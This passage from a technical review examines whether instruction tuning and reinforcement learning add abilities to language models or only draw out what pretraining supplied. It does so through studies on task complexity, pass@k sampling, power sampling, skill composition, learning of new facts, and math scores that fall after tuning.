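In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues put all three arguments on one scale. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights for free. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and weights $\theta$, the task complexity is

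$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the weights, and its score is its average over the task's questions. A program that solves 90% of school math problems without a model would have to contain everything needed to read the problems and work them out, but with a good model it might contain little more than a prompt. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would need very long programs without a pretrained model need only short ones with one.

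No general method can find the shortest program, so researchers can only write programs that work and measure their length. Each length is an upper bound on the complexity, because a shorter program might exist. A low value is therefore good evidence that a model needs little help, but a high value may only mean that nobody has found a shorter program.

Each program in the experiments consisted of a Python script and any examples or add-on weights it used. Standard software libraries did not count towards its length. The researchers measured the size of text by how well the model itself could compress it, so a token to which the model gives probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10. Text that the model already finds predictable therefore adds almost nothing to a program's length.

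Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of programs, one for each argument. Some put examples in a prompt, some stored between 8 and 32,768 examples and tuned the model on them, and some stored LoRA weights. They used checkpoints of SmolLM3 (3B) and Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) from before mid-training, which matters because Olmo 3's mid-training data included instructions.

Unaided, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly 90 words of plain text) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of that program may have been the script, since a prompting script alone takes 3,704 bits. The remainder is too small to teach a model arithmetic, so pretraining must have supplied nearly all of the ability behind that score. Similarly, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to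 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

Further gains required much longer programs. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph, brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. It was about 275 times as long as the first program and added only six points. Even longer programs barely improved the score. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, tuning on a subset of examples among the medium ones, and LoRA among the longest.

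### Before and after post-training

The same measure can show what post-training adds. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After the main stage of pretraining, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys rules such as using no commas, the best program after pretraining reached 68.5% and was about 25 million bits long. For the post-trained model, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach.

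But the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for these two tests, which the researchers say could partly explain the result. The weights may now contain information that a program had to supply before post-training. The comparison also spans mid-training, which used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, so the shorter programs can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

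SmolLM3 also fits less well with the idea that tuning only makes existing abilities easier to reach. Its best score rose from 58.4% before mid-training to 82.8% after post-training on GSM8K, and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. If the later stages had only made abilities easier to reach, some program should have brought the earlier checkpoint to the higher scores, but none that the researchers tried did. Even reaching 58.4% on GSM8K took a program of about 50 billion bits. That is about the size of a complete new set of 3 billion 16-bit weights, so the program can hardly count as a small adjustment to the model.

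### The case from larger tuning sets

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, looked at what happens when a tuning set grows. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of tasks such as math, coding and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as

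$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 4, for example, 16 times as many examples would double the accuracy.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. This is evidence that the later examples taught more than the form of an answer.

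Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's examples and one on 1,000 examples from the task itself. On GSM8K, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the task version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the task version's 0.24% of the time. A model can evidently win such comparisons with well-presented wrong answers. This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, which came mainly from preference judgements. On the questions with several steps, however, the judge favoured the more accurate model.

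Their last experiment tested whether tuning can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended and wrote two questions about each. The direct question asked about the event itself, while the two-step question needed one more fact, such as the name of the father of a singer in the news. They compared the base model with a version tuned on two-step questions that used only older facts.

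| How the model got the new facts | Base, direct | Tuned, direct | Base, two-step | Tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It did not | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Further tuning on the events | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| The event in the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

Both models clearly learned new facts from tuning, so pretraining is not the only source of knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that tuning for reasoning makes a model better at absorbing new facts. The evidence for that is weaker, because the reasoning-tuned model's lead on the direct questions shrank from 24 points before either model had seen the events to 16 afterwards. The base model also missed half of the direct questions even when the prompt contained the answer, probably because it had trouble with the format, which would lower its other scores too.

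Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis can hold even if a few examples don't bring a model to its best possible score. Their definition includes a target score, and a task may need little information to reach 70% but a great deal to reach 80%. This fits both sets of results but makes the claim weaker than LIMA's. They don't specify how short a "short" program must be or how high a "high" score must be. They also claim only that many such tasks exist, so a single task that needs a lot of tuning can't refute the claim. Plotting score against program length is more useful than deciding whether tuning is superficial, because the curve shows how much help a particular base model needs for a particular task.

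### Potential waiting to be drawn out

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the hypothesis wrong but agrees with much of the thinking behind it. He proposes what he calls the elicitation theory, in which the base model sets most of a finished model's potential and post-training draws it out. He compares this to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and spends the year making the car faster. For example, the Allen Institute for AI released two versions of its small model OLMoE Instruct that differed mainly in post-training, and the average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

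That gain shows how much a developer can get from nearly the same pretraining, but it does not show that the pretrained model already had everything that later training drew out. Lambert counts mid-training as a method of elicitation, and mid-training can add a lot of new text on the subjects the benchmarks test.

He objects to LIMA because a few thousand examples can change a model's style and chat benchmark scores without changing its harder skills. He points out that Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's dataset alone. He also cites base models that learn to write out long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on math problems, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He now expects the elicitation theory to hold mainly for lighter post-training. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 model took about 5% as many GPU hours as its pretraining,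 but that share has since grown at the leading companies.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both Lambert and Raghavendra and colleagues that their version is not contradicted if reaching the very best performance takes much more training. This answers the point about small datasets, but it does not settle whether heavy reinforcement learning creates abilities, because they tested only fully post-trained models and did not measure the effect of reinforcement learning separately.

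### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), another group of critics, tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. The last step in a language model multiplies a vector $h$, which the earlier layers have computed from the text so far, by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each possible next token. They changed only $W$ in a base model, training the change to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. They reasoned that changing $W$ can restyle an answer but can't alter how the model relates one part of the text to another.

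| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| Base with a new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues calculated that the new output layer recovered on average 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative. The new layer also eliminated toxic and harmful answers in their tests. The chat and base models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the new layer removed nearly all of the difference.

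Even with the new output layer, the base model got one GSM8K problem wrong. In the problem, a customer spends \$204, \$160 and \$330 on pastries, for a total of \$694. The original base model added up the prices of single dozens and ignored how many the customer bought. With the new output layer, it worked out all three amounts correctly but gave their total as \$894. The chat model gave the right total. Chen and colleagues take such errors as a sign that tuning also improves reasoning and the use of context.

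This shows that a new output layer cannot reproduce everything that tuning does, but the base model may still have had the rest. A prompt alters what all the layers compute, so it can bring out an ability that no change to the output layer could reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply similarly that they see no reason to call only output-layer changes superficial. When they trained just the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than those from their other methods. To show that tuning had added the arithmetic, Chen and colleagues would need to find that the base model also fails with good prompts and other light adjustments.

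### Worked examples in place of tuning

If tuning mainly makes abilities easier to reach, worked examples in a prompt should often have the same effect. This possibility came up in a debate about emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. A large model that succeeds with a few-shot prompt may have become better at learning tasks from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) without gaining a separate ability for each task.

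In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of pretraining, in-context learning and tuning by testing base and tuned models with and without worked examples in the prompt. Testing base models without examples shows what pretraining supplies on its own. Adding examples shows the effect of in-context learning, and testing tuned models without examples shows whether tuning can replace the examples.

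*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) describes the findings of an earlier study that all three worked on. Base models given no examples generally could not solve complex tasks that required more than recall. The earlier team argued that in-context learning is a simpler explanation for many apparently emergent abilities, and that the abilities of tuned models do not go far beyond those of base models. Base models often just continue a bare question instead of answering it, so their failures are more informative when compared with the few-shot results than on their own.

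The later study tested the link between tuning and in-context learning directly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on 37 of the tasks used for FLAN. They then gave the base models worked examples and the tuned models only an instruction, and compared how they did on tasks from the tuning data, related tasks and quite different ones.

They also tuned versions of each model to write their own worked examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model to see whether its answers improved. This tests understanding a task separately from solving it, since a model might write good examples of a new task and still get the answer wrong. The examples did let the base model handle tasks outside the tuning data, so the tuned version had learned to recognise what task a new instruction described.

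The tuned model usually did well zero-shot on the tasks where the base model did well few-shot, and the rank correlation between their scores was statistically significant. Both models got worse when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic or replaced helpful labels such as "Premise" with neutral ones such as "Input 1". On tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tests, no tuned model solved a task that its base model could not solve with examples in the prompt.

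These results suggest that if a lightly tuned model succeeds at a task, its base model may well succeed too when given suitable examples. A tester can check this without training the model further.

### From correlation to a limit

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data sets a limit on what a tuned model can do, with some influence from the tuning data. A correlation between base and tuned scores cannot show this by itself. Suppose a base model prompted with examples scores 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% on four tasks, and its tuned version scores 40%, 55%, 75% and 90%. The rank correlation is perfect because the tasks rank in the same order for both models. But the tuned model scores at least 20 points higher on every task, so tuning could have added a lot of skill without changing the order.

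The finding that no tuned model solved a BIG-bench task that its base model could not bears more directly on the argument, but all versions scored close to random guessing on those tasks. Two models that both fail a hard test will have similar scores whether they fail because of a limit set by pretraining, their small size or the choice of tuning data. The tuning data in this study came from standard language tasks, and the models had at most 13 billion weights. Tuned models also tended to do better on tasks close to their tuning data, which suggests that such data can extend what a model does, although this trend was not statistically significant in the closest test.

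A base model can also do more than its few-shot score shows. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits of help to reach its best score on GSM8K, far more than the shortest prompts supplied. In-context learning can fail while other abilities survive. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which a model that continued pretraining on a new language lost almost all its in-context learning within 2,000 steps but could still learn to predict the new language. A researcher who tested it only with worked examples would have underestimated what it had learned.

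To test properly for a limit, a researcher would take a task that the tuned model solves and try hard to get the same result from its exact base model, using many kinds of prompt, repeated samples and small amounts of training. If all of these failed, the claim that tuning never goes beyond pretraining would be in doubt. If a very small amount of training succeeded, the base model was probably already close to having the ability. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also suggest that worries about AI as an existential threat are overstated, but their results on small, lightly tuned models are too narrow to support that.

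Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, also argues that pretraining limits what later training can do, and like LIMA uses a small tuning set as evidence. Yang describes tuning a model on only 1,000 questions with long worked solutions written by one of Google's Gemini models. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. About half of the final answers in the training set were wrong, so the model probably learned a way of working through problems more than the answers themselves. Yang concludes that the ability to reason was already in the pretrained weights and that no later training can bring out what pretraining did not supply.

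However, this experiment started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. The result shows that a small dataset can greatly improve a tuned model, but not how much of the ability came from pretraining and how much from Qwen's own post-training. Starting from the base version would have been a fairer test. Tuning can also improve the model more than these 1,000 examples did. A version of the 32B model that DeepSeek tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same test, and Yang leaves open whether a much smaller set could match it.

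## Whether later training adds abilities the base model lacked

When a tuned model solves a problem, its base model may also solve it reliably with the right prompt, in which case tuning mainly saved users the trouble of finding that prompt. The base model may instead succeed only once in fifty or once in a thousand tries. Or it may fail on every try, over as many tries as it is practical to run, and only then is there good reason to think that later training added the ability.

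Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning could add abilities in different ways. In instruction tuning, the model usually trains on responses written by someone else, so it can learn from a solution it would never have produced. In reinforcement learning, it trains on its own answers, so it has to get some of them right, as in the scheme of Song and colleagues. A model that succeeds on 2% of tries gets at least one right answer in a batch of 16 about 28% of the time. If it succeeds once in 100,000 tries, only about one batch in 6,000 contains anything to learn from.

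### Counting tries with pass@k

Researchers usually measure rare successes with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on 2% of tries fails 256 times in a row with probability $0.98^{256}$, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99.4%. But someone who samples only one answer will probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

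Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Testers therefore draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If one of four answers is correct and $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5.

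The 99.4% figure applies to a single problem, but benchmarks report an average over many. A model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others would also have an average success rate of 2%, but its pass@256 would be only 2%.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right one within 16 tries 99% of the time. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but picking numbers at random would still get 23% of the problems right within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in code, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. In mathematics, somebody has to read the reasoning to rule them out.

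A model that fails on every try may still be able to solve the problem. With a success rate of 0.3% per try, it would fail 1,024 times in a row about 5% of the time. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) therefore asks whether correct solutions are frequent enough to appear within a feasible number of tries, and treats the answer as dependent on the sampling budget and method.

### Base models that catch up

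The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning adds little comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on math problems. Both got the same prompt without worked examples, which if anything handicaps a base model. The trained versions did better on a single try, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 tries.

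Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

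Accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while the share solved within 256 tries fell by five points. This drop is less general than Yue and colleagues suggest, because three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared matched or slightly beat the base model on new problems at 256 tries. It is safer to conclude that this training hardly changed which problems the model could solve given enough tries.

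A problem-by-problem comparison supports the same conclusion. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a list of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model did not, but that starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the coding result concerns reinforcement learning, not a base model.

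To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to the hardest problems. The model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 on the AIME after they removed problems that were easy to guess. They were generous about what counted as valid in at least one case. One solution they print as correct is for a problem that asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model reaches the right equation, but it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when adding four numbers, and it subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors happen to cancel, giving the right answer of 73.

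Supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning had a different effect. DeepSeek tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its R1 model, and the resulting model scored well above the base model at every number of tries. This kind of tuning (distillation) uses the same loss as instruction tuning. A tuned model's success is therefore weak evidence of its base model's ability when the tuning data came from a stronger model and covered the skill in question.

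### Would more or different reinforcement learning help?

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems its base model cannot. The work usually cited in reply is ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning. *CoScale-RL* (2026) reports that ProRL's developers claim it extends what a model can solve, but finds such gains hard to get without a large supervised dataset. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes raised pass@256 and sometimes lowered it, with an average slightly below the base model's. It argues that a curriculum built around the limit of what the model can solve does better.

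The stage before reinforcement learning may matter as well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares two ways of training the same pretraining checkpoint. When supervised tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single try but did little for success over many tries. When reinforcement learning started directly from the checkpoint, success within 32 tries rose too. The proposed explanation is that supervised tuning had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, which left fewer for reinforcement learning to find. That is plausible, but 32 tries is a small budget. Some of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed hundreds of tries to catch up with their trained versions, so a lead at 32 could disappear with more tries.

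All these experiments used far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies now do, so a flat pass@256 after 450 steps on 2,000 problems is poor evidence about those companies' newest models.

### Picking out the base model's best answers

As *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out, pass@k shows that a correct answer is reachable but not how a model spreads its probability over different answers. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's own good answers more likely, a tester might get a similar effect by favouring answers that the base model already rates as probable. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with what they call the power distribution,

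$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha,$$

where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for a whole answer $x$. They set $\alpha$ to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature, a common way to favour likely tokens, applies the power to one token at a time, so it can favour a different choice from the power distribution. Suppose one opening of a solution has probability 0.40 and always leads to the same answer, while another has probability 0.60, split evenly between two different answers. With a power of 4, the first opening's chance under low-temperature sampling depends on $0.40^4$ relative to $0.60^4$, which gives 16%. Under the power distribution, it depends on $0.40^4$ relative to $0.30^4 + 0.30^4$, which gives 61%.

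There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes 192 tokens, goes back to a random point, rewrites the text from there and usually keeps the version to which the model assigns a higher probability. It repeats the rewriting step ten times before writing the next 192 tokens. For math problems, this takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The program never checks an answer against the correct one.

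| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | Qwen2.5-7B, math | Qwen2.5-7B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on math | 78.5% | 53.7% | 74.0% | 56.1% |

On math, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning when each model gave a single answer, and it required no training. Low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from power sampling, so a study that samples a base model only at the standard temperature can greatly overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. The coding comparison favors power sampling because the competing models had trained only on math. Qwen2.5's pretraining also probably included instruction data, so these results may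 not hold for a base model pretrained without it. The third model in the study, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was not a base model.

Later work supports the practical finding but casts doubt on the theory. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that neither method gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. They compared Power-SMC with a cruder program that writes 16 answers in parallel and keeps copies of only the four most probable every 64 tokens. On math problems, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with the crude program, 70.6% with Power-SMC and 63.1% at low temperature. When Talwar and colleagues trained the same base model to follow the power distribution closely, its answers became too short.

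The crude program uses only the base model's probabilities, so its success suggests that many correct answers were already among those to which the base model assigned the highest probabilities, and that sampling a single answer at the standard temperature did not find them.

### Combining known skills

Critics of Yue and colleagues argue that familiar math benchmarks are a poor test of new abilities, because the base models could already solve most of the problems given enough tries. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeats, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned each function through supervised training on its own correct answers (rejection fine-tuning). It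 then had to predict the result of applying several functions in a row, without seeing their definitions.

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. The test chains used functions that did not appear in this second round of training. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs never raised accuracy on chains of three above 2.6%, and reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on chains of three near zero. So the gain required both the pairs and reinforcement learning.

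In the pass@k results for single functions and pairs, the untrained model caught up with the trained one as the number of tries grew, as in the math experiments. For chains of five, however, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points on one try to about 25 points at 1,024 tries. If training had only made existing answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed. The skill also carried over to a number puzzle called Countdown, but only for a model that had first learned the puzzle's basic operations. That model's accuracy at the easiest level tested rose from about 17% to 35%.

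This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add something, although the starting point was an instruct model with extra supervised training. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models trained on separate math skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed problems that needed two together. The models had practiced the skills only in isolation, an approach that also failed for Yuan and colleagues. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary math problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A model with 8 billion weights solved 73.7% of chains of three problems when its training included these pairs, compared with 46.4% when it did not.

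*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Its reinforcement learning included chains of three to five subproblems that the model could already solve separately. The model improved only if supervised tuning had included some two-part chains.

### When no correct solution ever turns up

Qu's experiment offers a likely explanation. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves every digit one place to the left and the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Each test problem mixed two to four of these steps. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, sampled 64 answers to each of 150 problems, and then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. Two of the models appear below.

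| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B, 64 tries before RL | Qwen3 1.7B, 1 try after RL | Gemma 3 1B, 64 tries before RL | Gemma 3 1B, 1 try after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed problems | 3.3% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 23.4% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed problems | 18.0% | 45.2% | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed problems | 89.3% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% |

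After being trained on F and G separately, Qwen3 carried out each perfectly but never combined them correctly, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward. Training on a hundred worked combinations was enough to produce occasional successes, which reinforcement learning then made more frequent. This fits the earlier results, because Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve pairs of functions some of the time. Training on pairs therefore had successes to reinforce, and the model also improved on longer chains that it had almost never solved.

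Gemma also fits the pattern, although it went from no successes to 47.6%. Qu found that before training, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. If it solved each of those six once, that is about one success in 21,000 tries. The test before training sampled only 9,600 answers and found no successes, so someone who relied on it would have concluded that reinforcement learning created the ability, when it had amplified something extremely rare.

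Supervised training on the 300 worked combinations alone raised Qwen3's accuracy on one try from zero to 75%, before any reinforcement learning. Whether this added an ability depends partly on how ability is defined. The base model never succeeded in thousands of tries, but a few hundred short examples count as little help by the measure of task complexity.

Tests of separate skills can also mislead. The models trained on F and then on mixed problems used G correctly in some solutions, but scored close to zero when asked to apply G by itself. Qu acknowledges that the results come from small models on a toy task, and that no one has yet shown that testing skills separately predicts more than measuring whole solutions does.

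### Studies that control the pretraining data

With ordinary models, nobody outside the developer can rule out that a seemingly new strategy was in the pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model on known chains of symbol-rewriting steps. When then rewarded only for correct final answers, the model learned to solve held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given many more tries. Its solutions showed that it first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts and reuse them. Rejection fine-tuning improved performance early but then stalled, and many of the shortcuts it produced were invalid.

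They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found compressed solutions within 16 tries that it had rarely found in 1,024 tries before. Training may therefore have amplified an existing ability, but one that appeared so rarely that a tester could easily have missed it.

The same study found that the shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had organized the single steps into procedures. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also report that results depended strongly on pretraining. They used chess as a controlled setting and then trained a 1-billion-weight model on math. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and reached higher final performance. A trained model's success is therefore evidence that its base model had useful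 ingredients, even if the base model could not have solved the problem itself.

### New facts

Facts differ from skills because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a singer's birthplace, from other facts. Early studies suggested that tuning is a poor way to teach facts. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models tuned on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but came little closer to its factual accuracy. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that a model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during supervised tuning. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it became more likely to give false answers about things it had known.

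Tuning can still teach a model new facts, though slowly. Llama 3 8B learned recent news events when Raghavendra and colleagues tuned it on them. Yang attributes the difficulty to a shortage of text, since a model needs to see a fact in many forms and a small specialist collection states most facts only once or twice. His remedy is to have a language model generate a large and varied body of text from the collection and to continue pretraining on that.

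Reinforcement learning seems mainly to help a model recall facts it already has. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on three sets of factual questions. The trained models did much better with up to 64 tries, and their lead shrank as the number approached 256. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning makes suppressed knowledge easier to recall and mostly does not add facts. Guessing may explain some of the shrinking lead, because 256 tries at a question about a year or a country will often include the right answer.

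A tuned model's correct answer to a factual question is fairly good evidence that the base model had stored the fact, unless the fact appeared in the tuning data or the model could look it up. The clearest exceptions are facts about events after the pretraining cutoff, which the base model cannot have read about.

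## Abilities and properties that tuning weakens or hides

A tuned model may get a question wrong because its base model never had the ability to answer it, because tuning damaged that ability, or because the test hid an ability that the tuned model still has. Anyone who concludes that the base model lacks the ability has to rule out the last two explanations.

Instruction tuning can make a model's answers less accurate. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 and other base models on several instruction datasets, either changing all the weights (full tuning) or training only a small LoRA add-on. With LoRA, the models mostly produced the tokens their base models would have produced, and their answers were the most accurate. Full tuning changed many more tokens and made the answers less accurate. The wrong words often came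 from tuning examples on similar subjects. However, the learning rate was five times the peak rate for tuning OLMo 2, and higher rates tend to cause more forgetting, so tuning at a lower rate may do less harm.

### Math scores that fall after tuning

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report much larger losses. They compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion weights, with their tuned versions. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, seven of the eight base models did better than their tuned versions when the prompt had no worked examples. With eight examples, the tuned versions did better in half the pairs. The table gives pass@20 scores.

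| Model | No examples: base | No examples: tuned | Eight examples: base | Eight examples: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

The largest gap without examples was 32.67 points, for Llama 3 70B. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model depend more on worked examples to bring out its reasoning. The tuned models' recovery with examples shows that they had not lost the arithmetic. But the test was not the same for the base and tuned models.

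For each base model, the program produced 20 different answers by starting with each of the 20 most likely first tokens and then always choosing the most likely next token. For the tuned models, it drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power of 20. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the less likely one then comes up about once in 3,300 samples. The tuned models' 20 answers must therefore have been nearly identical, so in effect these models had one try while the base models had 20. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left testing both kinds of model with the same sampling method to future work.

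They also extracted answers differently for the two kinds of model. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out the first final answer from their text.

Some of the scores suggest a fault in the test. Without examples in the prompt, the tuned Kimi K2 scored 17 points lower than the tuned Qwen3 0.6B, a model more than a thousand times smaller. Yet Kimi K2 solved 94.2% of Math-500, a set of harder problems. Four tuned models, ranging from 8 billion weights to about a trillion, all scored between 67% and 70% on GSM8K. A real loss of ability would be unlikely to leave all four at nearly the same level, but a prompt or scoring program that caused about a third of the answers to be marked wrong could produce this pattern.

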